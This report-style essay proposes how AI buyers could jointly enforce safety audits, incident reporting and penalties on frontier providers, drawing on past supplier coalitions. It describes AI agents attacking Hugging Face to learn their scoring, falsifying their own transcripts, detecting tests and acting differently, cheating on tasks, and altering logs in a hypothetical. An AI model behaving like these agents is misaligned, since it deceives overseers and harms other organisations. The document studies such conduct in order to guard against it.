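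OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. On the last visit they received 1,196, from a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Without duplicates, the two sets came to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had over 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

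They checked the records in a way other auditors could copy. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the records covered a bit over 90% of what agents did there.

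| Question | What Wijk and colleagues could answer |
|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Why did they attack? | Mainly to learn how their test was scored, judging by their recorded reasoning |
| Could the records be trusted? | Mostly, but agents had falsified small parts of over 7% of the transcripts |
| Did OpenAI intend to release the main model? | No, according to OpenAI |
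| Did the agents' behaviour belong to a wider pattern, and how did it arise in training? | Outside the agreed scope |
| Did OpenAI's safeguards work, and would its planned changes help? | Outside the agreed scope |

A customer deciding whether to stay with OpenAI would probably care most about the last two rows. The report describes in detail what the agents did over a few days, but it wasn't designed to establish whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

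The investigators could not use the main model, so they couldn't test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI said it had also closed the model to its own researchers. There were so many long transcripts that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to interpret the behaviour they reviewed charitably.

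OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that some of their wording reflected a worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

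Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* disagreed about the report's value. One thought it could not be called independent, because METR's access to future incidents depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Others noted that OpenAI had let the investigators return with better data, and that a limited outside report was much better than the company's own account alone. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called the exercise an excellent precedent.

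The critics' concern is reasonable, though the report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. A contract could address much of that concern by giving customers the right to an investigation after any serious incident, with the investigator setting the dates and questions. The company could then not punish a harsh report by refusing access next time. The cost would be manageable. The investigators used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which would have come to about $13,000 each for thirty buyers, plus the cost of staff.

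### Test awareness

Tests of a model may mislead if the model detects them, because it may give the answers its evaluators hope for and behave differently in use. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Apollo and OpenAI had already found evidence of this in 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and it broke fewer rules when it recognised one, so some of the improvement may not have carried over to ordinary use.

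A small experiment suggests that the problem has grown. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but cheating by the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. It used one task and told the models outright about the test, so it doesn't measure how often they would guess that they were being tested.

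Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, for example by using tools and data like those in a real office. They can also examine records of how agents behaved in real work, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but this requires the provider's or customer's cooperation. The records may also become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected.

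### Frequent updates and confidential evidence

AI companies also replace their models faster than auditors can audit them. Gray Swan, an AI security company that publishes test results, lists five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A yearly audit like the one Illinois will require could describe models that customers no longer use. It makes more sense for a yearly audit to examine how the company tests and secures its models in general, and for a laboratory to run a shorter set of tests on each new model. Providers would also have to tell customers when they changed a model or its safeguards, since the old results might no longer apply.

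Confidentiality is a harder problem. A provider has good reasons to hide how it trained a model, and a detailed account of how agents attacked a company could help other attackers. But a buyer who sees only a short public summary has to trust whoever wrote it. A coalition could appoint a few technical experts, bound to secrecy, to read the full report and tell members whether the provider had met the requirement. Members would learn less than they might like, but they wouldn't have to rely on the provider's own claim that it had complied.

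### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Some results are already public. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 kinds of test, including one that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, with five repeats of each version. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

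The rates in the table cover eight of the 20 models tested and come from Gray Swan's website and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
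| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A coalition could use these figures now, for example by requiring a rate below 10% for any agent that can delete files or make payments. It should set the limit per model, not per company, because Google's models alone range from 8% to almost 63%. A good score is also weak evidence about the whole company. OpenAI's rates were low, but its agents had broken into Hugging Face less than five months earlier, mostly using a model that outsiders could not test.

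Large differences in measured cheating rates probably reflect real differences between models, but small ones may not. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, while Gray Swan found no difference between them. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that AISI tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks and found attempts to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitoring may miss some attempts.

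Test results also depend on how carefully testers check for cheating. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) individually examined 1,518 cybersecurity runs by 22 models. When the models were not warned against cheating, they cheated in 37.1% of their apparent successes. Other researchers had found 3.4% in an earlier study. The studies differed in other ways, so closer checking may explain only part of the gap.

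Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This makes the scores harder to manipulate, but it also prevents buyers from inspecting the questions. Gray Swan also sells security products to AI developers and their customers, and its change log records a credit to Meta on the cheating test. A coalition would want to know what Meta contributed and which developers are Gray Swan's clients.

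Cheating agents are mostly a risk to the customers who use them, but the tracker also covers risks to other people. For 54 models, Gray Swan measures how often an attempt to get help with biological weapons defeats the safeguards. The rate is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Even at 2.9%, an attacker would have about even odds of getting through at least once in 24 attempts if each attempt were independent, although the answer might not be of much use. A coalition could set a limit on this rate too.

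### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create an industry standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

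The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. He expected most of the money to come from the industry, because large-scale testing needs highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that FINRA is also industry-funded, but that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies wanted federal oversight too, but Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

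As planned, the Standards Authority would resemble the early Responsible Care programme more than FINRA. A broker generally has to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so expulsion can end its business, but an AI company that left the Authority could keep selling its models. And if three companies provided most of the Authority's funding, it might be as reluctant to discipline them as the chemical association was to expel dues-paying members.

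Competitors have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He agrees that AI needs safeguards but objects to industry leaders writing the rules for everyone else. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Both men run rival companies, but strict and expensive rules could protect the largest developers from smaller ones.

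The Authority could still give every provider the same tests, which would spare a coalition the expense of designing its own. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a board on which each company has a seat alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Without such an agency, buyers could ask to help choose the independent directors and ask that those directors hold a majority.

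Buyers could also ask the Authority to assign auditors itself and pay them from a common fund, so that no company could choose a lenient one. The Authority should publish results for each model, including failures, and cover models that companies use only internally. Smaller developers should be able to take the same tests at an affordable price, which would partly answer Gomez's objection.

In return, customers could supply the penalty that the Authority lacks. Each could require in its contracts that the provider hold a current certificate, and reserve the right to cancel if the Authority withdraws it. A provider that lost its certificate might then lose orders. But if the Authority were too lenient to withdraw certificates, these contracts would protect providers from criticism without making anyone safer.

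## The features a credible coalition of AI buyers would need

The earlier cases differ in who made the rules, who checked them and what happened to suppliers that broke them.

| Case | Who wrote the rules | Who paid for checks | Sanction | Market coverage | What became public | Legal form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Chemical manufacturers | Members graded themselves | Peer pressure, no expulsions | About a third of the plants studied | No firm's own results | Trade association rule | Pollution fell no faster than elsewhere; accidents probably fell |
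| Bangladesh Accord | Brands and unions | Brands | Lost orders for factories, arbitration for brands | 60–70% of the industry, with the Alliance | Inspection reports, supplier list | Contract enforceable in court | Conditions improved, amid other reforms |
| Bangladesh Alliance | Retailers | The Alliance, for committee checks | Suspension by all 29 members | 600–700 factories | Progress reports | Agreement among companies | Better safety committees; the wider safety gain faded |
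| Food audits | Private bodies that retailers recognise | Usually the supplier | Each retailer decides | Most large retailers' suppliers | Little beyond certificates | Condition of purchase | High marks for plants behind deadly outbreaks |
| Gujarat's new audits | State regulator | Central fund | Closure, seldom imposed | 233 plants in the trial | Little; reports went to the regulator | State law | Emissions 28% lower |
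| Tanker inspections | Oil companies | The company considering the ship | Each company decides | About 1,750 new reports a month | Little; buyers, ports and governments see reports | Shared database | Effect on accidents unknown |
| Leapfrog | Employers | Hospitals partly reported on themselves | Bad public grade | 2,400 participating hospitals | Every grade | Voluntary survey | Slow progress, no clear effect on deaths |
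| Soy moratorium | Grain traders | Working group, using government data | All traders refused the crop | 90% of the Amazon soy trade | Reports on violations | Voluntary agreement | Deforestation 35% lower on suitable land |
| Advertisers' alliance | Advertisers, agencies, platforms | Platforms reported on themselves | None, according to members | Up to 90% of marketing spending, by its parent body's count | Platforms' figures side by side | Shared definitions | Reported harm fell, with no comparison group |

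Gujarat's new audits and the soy moratorium have the best evidence of reducing harm to outsiders. Both used information that suppliers could not easily falsify and a penalty that suppliers had reason to fear. Both also had government help that AI buyers may lack. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and the Brazilian government had already paid for the satellite records.

Nine cases are too few to establish which features matter. Nearly every case differs from the others in several ways, so the soy moratorium's success could be due to its market coverage, its satellite monitoring or the campaign that started it. Even the two randomised trials, in Gujarat and Bangladesh, tested several changes together. The sample also includes only documented cases, so it misses coalitions that collapsed early and those whose suppliers complied so readily that nobody studied them. The features below are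 therefore reasonable guesses, some much better supported than others.

### Inspectors and sanctions

Independent inspection is the feature with the strongest evidence, which comes from the audit trial in Gujarat. An AI coalition could charge its members a fee, keep a list of qualified laboratories and pick one at random to inspect each model.

American universities have paid for inspections in a similar way. The Worker Rights Consortium, a nonprofit, checks the factories that make clothing with university logos. About 181 universities and colleges each paid it 1% of their income from licensing their logos, with a minimum of $1,500 and a maximum of $50,000, according to a letter about its plans from the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division (Pozen, 2011). Under those limits, the fees would raise between $270,000 and $9 million a year, none of it from factories or clothing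 companies. AI buyers who spent $6 billion a year with a provider could raise $6 million with a fee of 0.1% of that spending.

Laboratories would also need access to confidential records that doesn't depend on the provider's goodwill. Buyers' contracts could require the provider to open these records to whichever laboratory the coalition draws by lot, and treat a refusal as a breach. A shortage of laboratories is harder to fix. Drawing lots among three laboratories achieves little if all three also hope for work from the provider, so the coalition might have to fund new ones.

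Inspections matter much less if they have no consequences, as with Gap's early audits. Fixing penalties in advance makes it harder for members to excuse a favourite supplier, and it lets suppliers calculate how much they would lose from a breach. Penalties should also start small, because members are more likely to impose a penalty that doesn't hurt them too much. Under the Worker Rights Consortium's plan, a factory would first have a chance to correct a violation. If the violation persisted, the factory would be removed from an approved list, and clothing made there would lose a label advertising fair conditions.

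If a fixed penalty takes orders away from a provider whenever it reports an incident, the provider will report fewer incidents. A coalition could instead waive the penalty for a first incident that the provider reports on time and fixes, and impose a heavy one for an incident it hides.

Another problem is that leaving a frontier model provider may hurt the buyer more than the provider. Contracts for online services often give customers a partial refund when the service fails, and a safety clause could do the same when a laboratory confirms a breach. The buyer would then receive money for enforcing the clause and would not have to rewrite any software. None of the coalitions in the table relied on such refunds, so it is uncertain how well they would work. Providers might raise their prices to cover the expected cost.

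### Membership, votes and published results

No study has measured how losing the vote affects suppliers' conduct, so the case for keeping suppliers out of the vote rests on common sense and a few examples. Chemical manufacturers wrote rules they could satisfy by using less office paper, and online platforms helped write the standards that advertisers used to judge them.

Suppliers can reasonably object that they know what is technically possible, and that buyers acting alone may demand tests that don't work. So suppliers could submit public comments and answer questions, but not vote. The GovAI Coalition already treats vendors much like this, and the Worker Rights Consortium's board had 15 seats, none reserved for clothing companies or factories. The same limits should apply to cloud companies that sell frontier models or invest in their developers.

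The coalition should publish its list of members, its accounts, and how each member voted on the requirements. A supplier cannot fear a coalition whose size it doesn't know, and a secret group of large buyers would look far more like a conspiracy. Publishing the list does expose members to retaliation, as happened to X's advertisers and Brazil's soy traders, and some banks might join only if they could do so privately.

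The coalition should also publish its results, since Leapfrog's grades apparently led some patients to choose other hospitals. If providers object that a detailed report would reveal secrets, the coalition could publish only whether each model passed, failed or went untested because the provider refused. Unlike Leapfrog, it should not invent scores for providers that refuse.

### Market coverage

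The soy traders' success and Facebook's continued growth during the 2020 boycott suggest that a coalition should cover as much of the market as possible. But competition authorities worry most about large groups, and Pozen's letter approved the universities' plan partly because the factories involved would employ "only a tiny portion of the labor market".

How large a coalition needs to be depends on what it asks for. Suppose reporting incidents promptly and giving a laboratory access would cost a provider $50 million a year. Suppose also that the provider has a 50% margin, members could move half their spending, and enforcement is strong. If the provider could not resell the freed capacity, members would need to spend about $250 million a year with it to make refusal unprofitable, or about 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If it could resell 80% of the capacity, they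 would need to spend about $1.2 billion, which is still under 2% of that revenue.

A small coalition could enforce cheap requirements without controlling much of the market, but it could not force a provider to hold back a profitable model for six months, which might cost the provider billions of dollars.

### Harm to outsiders

Coalition members have little reason of their own to enforce a requirement that protects people outside the coalition. The soy traders enforced one for almost twenty years, but only after campaigners and large customers pressured them to. AI buyers would probably need similar pressure from their own customers, staff or investors.

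A coalition could also combine requirements that protect outsiders with ones that members want for themselves. For example, a single certificate could require both that a provider's agents rarely make unauthorised payments and that its safeguards stop most requests for help with biological weapons. A bank that insisted on the certificate to protect its accounts would also enforce the weapons requirement. The coalition should publish the results separately and require a pass on each, so that a good score for payments can't hide a bad one for weapons.

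Some buyers may refuse to join if the requirements make their preferred model less useful. Losing those buyers may be acceptable, since without the requirements the coalition would mostly protect its own members.

People who are harmed need a way to start a case, as the unions did in both of the Accord's arbitrations. The Worker Rights Consortium gave a third of its board seats to a student group that campaigns against sweatshops and another third to labour rights experts, though it reserved none for factory workers.

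The people AI might harm are harder to identify, since anybody could be the victim of next year's cyberattack. Any group that claims to speak for the public may have its own political aims. A coalition could choose organisations that deal with the consequences of particular harms, such as public health agencies for biological weapons and emergency response teams for cyberattacks. These organisations would need the power to demand an investigation, but no say over what members buy.

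### Joint commitment and competition law

A supplier has most reason to fear buyers who have promised one another to leave together, but that promise is also the most likely to draw scrutiny under American competition law. The table compares four ways to organise the threat to leave.

| Form | Why a supplier might take it seriously | Main weakness | Risk to buyers under American competition law |
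|---|---|---|---|
| Binding contract among buyers | Members can enforce each other's promises | Few buyers may sign | High |
| Shared reports, separate decisions | Many buyers learn of the same breach | Nobody has to act | Fairly low |
| The same clauses in separate contracts | Each buyer's contract sets a penalty | Buyers may not adopt the clauses | Moderate, and lower if the clauses are optional |
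| Government rule | Fines or loss of public contracts | A new government can change it | Low |

The Justice Department has declined to challenge examples of both intermediate forms. Its *Justice Department Reviews Manufacturers’ Plan to Share Information about Factory Workplace Conditions* (2006) describes one of them, a database planned by the Fair Factories Clearinghouse in which companies could share audits of the factories that supplied them. Each company would decide for itself what to contribute and where to buy, and outside lawyers would have to attend every membership meeting.

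The universities' plan went further. The Worker Rights Consortium drafted terms for universities to put in their contracts with clothing companies. A company would have to pay its factories enough to cover a living wage, which the Consortium estimated at three times the usual wage on average. It would also have to give each factory a contract of at least three years and accept binding arbitration over prices. Pozen wrote that the department had no intention of challenging the plan, because each university could leave the terms out of any contract and the plan might even increase competition by letting companies compete on working conditions.

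The binding promises in these terms were between clothing companies and the universities or factories they dealt with. No university had to punish a clothing company on another's behalf. AI buyers could copy this structure by having the coalition publish a model clause and letting each buyer decide whether to put it in its contract with a provider. A buyer that did so would be bound to apply the penalty but would have no obligation to the other members.

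The buyers would have to make their decisions separately in practice, not just on paper. If forty banks all signed the same clause the morning after a meeting, a court might well infer that they had agreed to do so. Members should not promise each other that they will adopt the clause, or punish those that don't. They should also set the size of any refund separately, because competitors who agree on a refund are agreeing on part of a price. The coalition could not then be sure that enough members would use the clause, but it could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much spending the signed clauses cover.

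The two letters give limited protection, and neither shows that a plan improved factories. They describe what the department intended to do at the time, based on the facts it had received, and private companies can still sue. The government has also become more hostile to common standards. In its recent cases against advertising agencies, the FTC alleged that they had worked through trade associations to set a common "Brand Safety Floor", and that the shared standards protected them from competing with one another. According to the FTC, all six of the largest agencies will be under orders in these cases if a judge approves the proposed one with Havas. An AI coalition should therefore leave every member free to set stricter or looser rules and to advertise the difference.

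A coalition could ask the Justice Department for a letter of its own. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that such letters often take months, and that the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. Its authors helped shape a bill on the subject, so they have a reason to stress these problems. A delay of months is a much less serious problem for buyers drafting a clause they will use for years than for AI developers responding to an attack.

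The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts whether AI developers should get special protection if they agree to slow the release of new abilities. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted government guidance, and some suggested review letters. One argued that the law may not allow safety benefits to offset harm to competition. Buyers would therefore do better to argue that test results help customers compare products, which is close to the reasoning in Pozen's letter.

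A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), might help buyers as well as developers. It would protect organisations that share information about certain serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and systems that escape human control. The protection would not cover boycotts.

Another part of the bill would allow agreements to delay or limit the "deployment" or "use" of AI if the organisations first notified the Justice Department. The boycott exclusion refers only to the part about sharing information. Buyers who agreed not to use a model until a laboratory had tested whether it could help with weapons might therefore be protected, although a court could read the bill more narrowly. The buyers would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. A requirement about bias or customers'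 data would probably not qualify.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A coalition that started now would have to work under existing law. Shared test results and optional clauses with automatic penalties seem to be the best compromise.

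### A missed incident report

Suppose forty buyers form a coalition along these lines and together spend $800 million a year with one provider. Contracts covering $500 million of that spending include the coalition's clause, which gives the provider 72 hours to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, including access by models the provider uses only internally. Each buyer sets its own refund for a missed report, and the refunds average 3% of a year's fees.

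During an internal test, one of the provider's agents breaks into a university's network. An engineer discovers this two days later, but managers decide that the agent did no damage and tell nobody.

| Day | What should happen | How the case could stall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The provider reports the incident | It stays silent, and no customer can see its internal tests |
| 20 | The university traces the break-in and complains to the coalition | It never notices, or accepts a private settlement |
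| 25 | The coalition draws an investigator by lot, who asks for the provider's logs | The provider argues that the clause doesn't cover internal models |
| 50 | The investigator reports that staff knew on day 2 | Logs are missing, or agents have altered them |
| 60 | A second investigator checks a sample, and the provider replies | The provider disputes the findings for months |
| 70 | The coalition publishes the breach, and each buyer decides what to do | Buyers wait to see what the others will do |

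The clause can reduce some of these delays by explicitly mentioning internal models, setting deadlines for replies and treating missing logs as a breach, but it cannot ensure that the university notices the break-in.

On day 70 the buyers react differently. A bank with the clause claims its refund and keeps using the model. A retailer that already has accounts with two providers moves its customer service to the other one. A hospital changes nothing, because its records system works with only this model. A state agency gives the provider a lower score in its next tender. A software company without the clause does nothing, because it hopes for early access to the provider's next release.

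The refunds cost the provider $15 million. Suppose departing buyers also move $40 million of yearly spending. If the provider resells half the freed capacity and has an 85% margin, it loses another $17 million in profit, for a total of $32 million, which is much more than it costs to send a report.

The provider may still have had good reason to stay silent. If it put the chance of discovery at one in ten, the expected penalty was only $3.2 million. Managers who thought a prompt report would cost $5 million in bad publicity would have hidden the incident. If random checks of the provider's logs raised the chance of discovery to one in four, the expected penalty would be $8 million, and reporting would be cheaper. The coalition might therefore gain more from paying for those checks than from persuading the hospital and the software company to act.

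### Signs that a coalition is serving as cover

Outsiders can look for several signs that a coalition protects reputations more than people:

- After two years, no supplier has failed a check or refused one.
- Every large supplier already met the requirements when the coalition adopted them.
- The coalition announces how many members it has, but not how much of their spending its clauses cover.
- Members sign new contracts with a supplier soon after a confirmed breach and give no reason.
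- Suppliers provide much of the money or lead the group that drafts the requirements.
- The coalition weakens or postpones a requirement just before a large supplier would have failed it.
- Members or suppliers cite the coalition when they lobby against a law on the same subject.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. For example, suppliers may all pass because they improved in order to pass, which is the coalition's purpose. But an innocent explanation would be hard to believe if several signs appeared together.

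Similar questions apply to a pledge that AI suppliers made in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised the White House independent audits and strong internal controls, while the United States would continue to rely on self-regulation. A "morally binding" promise made while the government holds back from regulating fits the pattern of cover, but the companies may still keep it.

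Buyers could ask each company to write its audit pledge into their contracts, with a refund if the audit doesn't take place. Each company has already made the promise in public, so a refusal would be evidence about whether it intends to keep it. Buyers should also ask who chose the auditor.

### Existing proposals for AI purchasing standards

Several proposals would use purchasing to make AI safer, but they focus mostly on what to ask of suppliers and less on how buyers should act together. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests that purchasing standards could require AI companies to meet preset risk benchmarks. Companies would disclose information in a standard form, so that buyers, insurers and investors without technical expertise could compare the companies. This would meet the need for published results and make it harder for companies to satisfy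 a requirement with vague documents.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues compare their idea to an American procedure for medical devices, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. But a frontier model is most worrying when it can do something its predecessors could not, which a comparison with older models might miss. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of complying with purchasing standards can keep smaller suppliers out, and they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public.

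AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, with especially strong rules for health and defence. It is the strongest of these proposals on independent inspection. Refusing to buy unaudited models would also let a government penalise their developers without the legal risk of a boycott. But AVERI warns that some developers don't sell to governments, and it is unsure whether demand from businesses and insurers would be enough to get those developers audited. A private coalition could try to reach some of them by asking for the same audits.

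Either proposal would need more laboratories. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, points out that for many other products that governments buy, recognised bodies set the standards and accredited laboratories test against them. AI had guidance documents but no comparable system. More organisations test AI models now, but buyers still have no established way to tell which are competent and independent. The AI companies' planned Standards Authority would certify auditors, which would leave suppliers with considerable influence over who inspects them.

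The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* addresses buyers' inexperience by proposing a shared source of advice for federal agencies that buy AI. This could help an agency recognise a supplier's evasive answer, which many of the GovAI Coalition's members struggle to do. The agency would still need a contract that penalises the supplier for giving one.

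The Worker Rights Consortium's plan for university clothing meets more of the requirements than any of these AI proposals. It had independent funding, public reports, graded penalties, optional clauses and board seats for campaigners. Its weakness as a model for AI is that universities can replace a clothing supplier more easily than AI buyers can replace an AI supplier.
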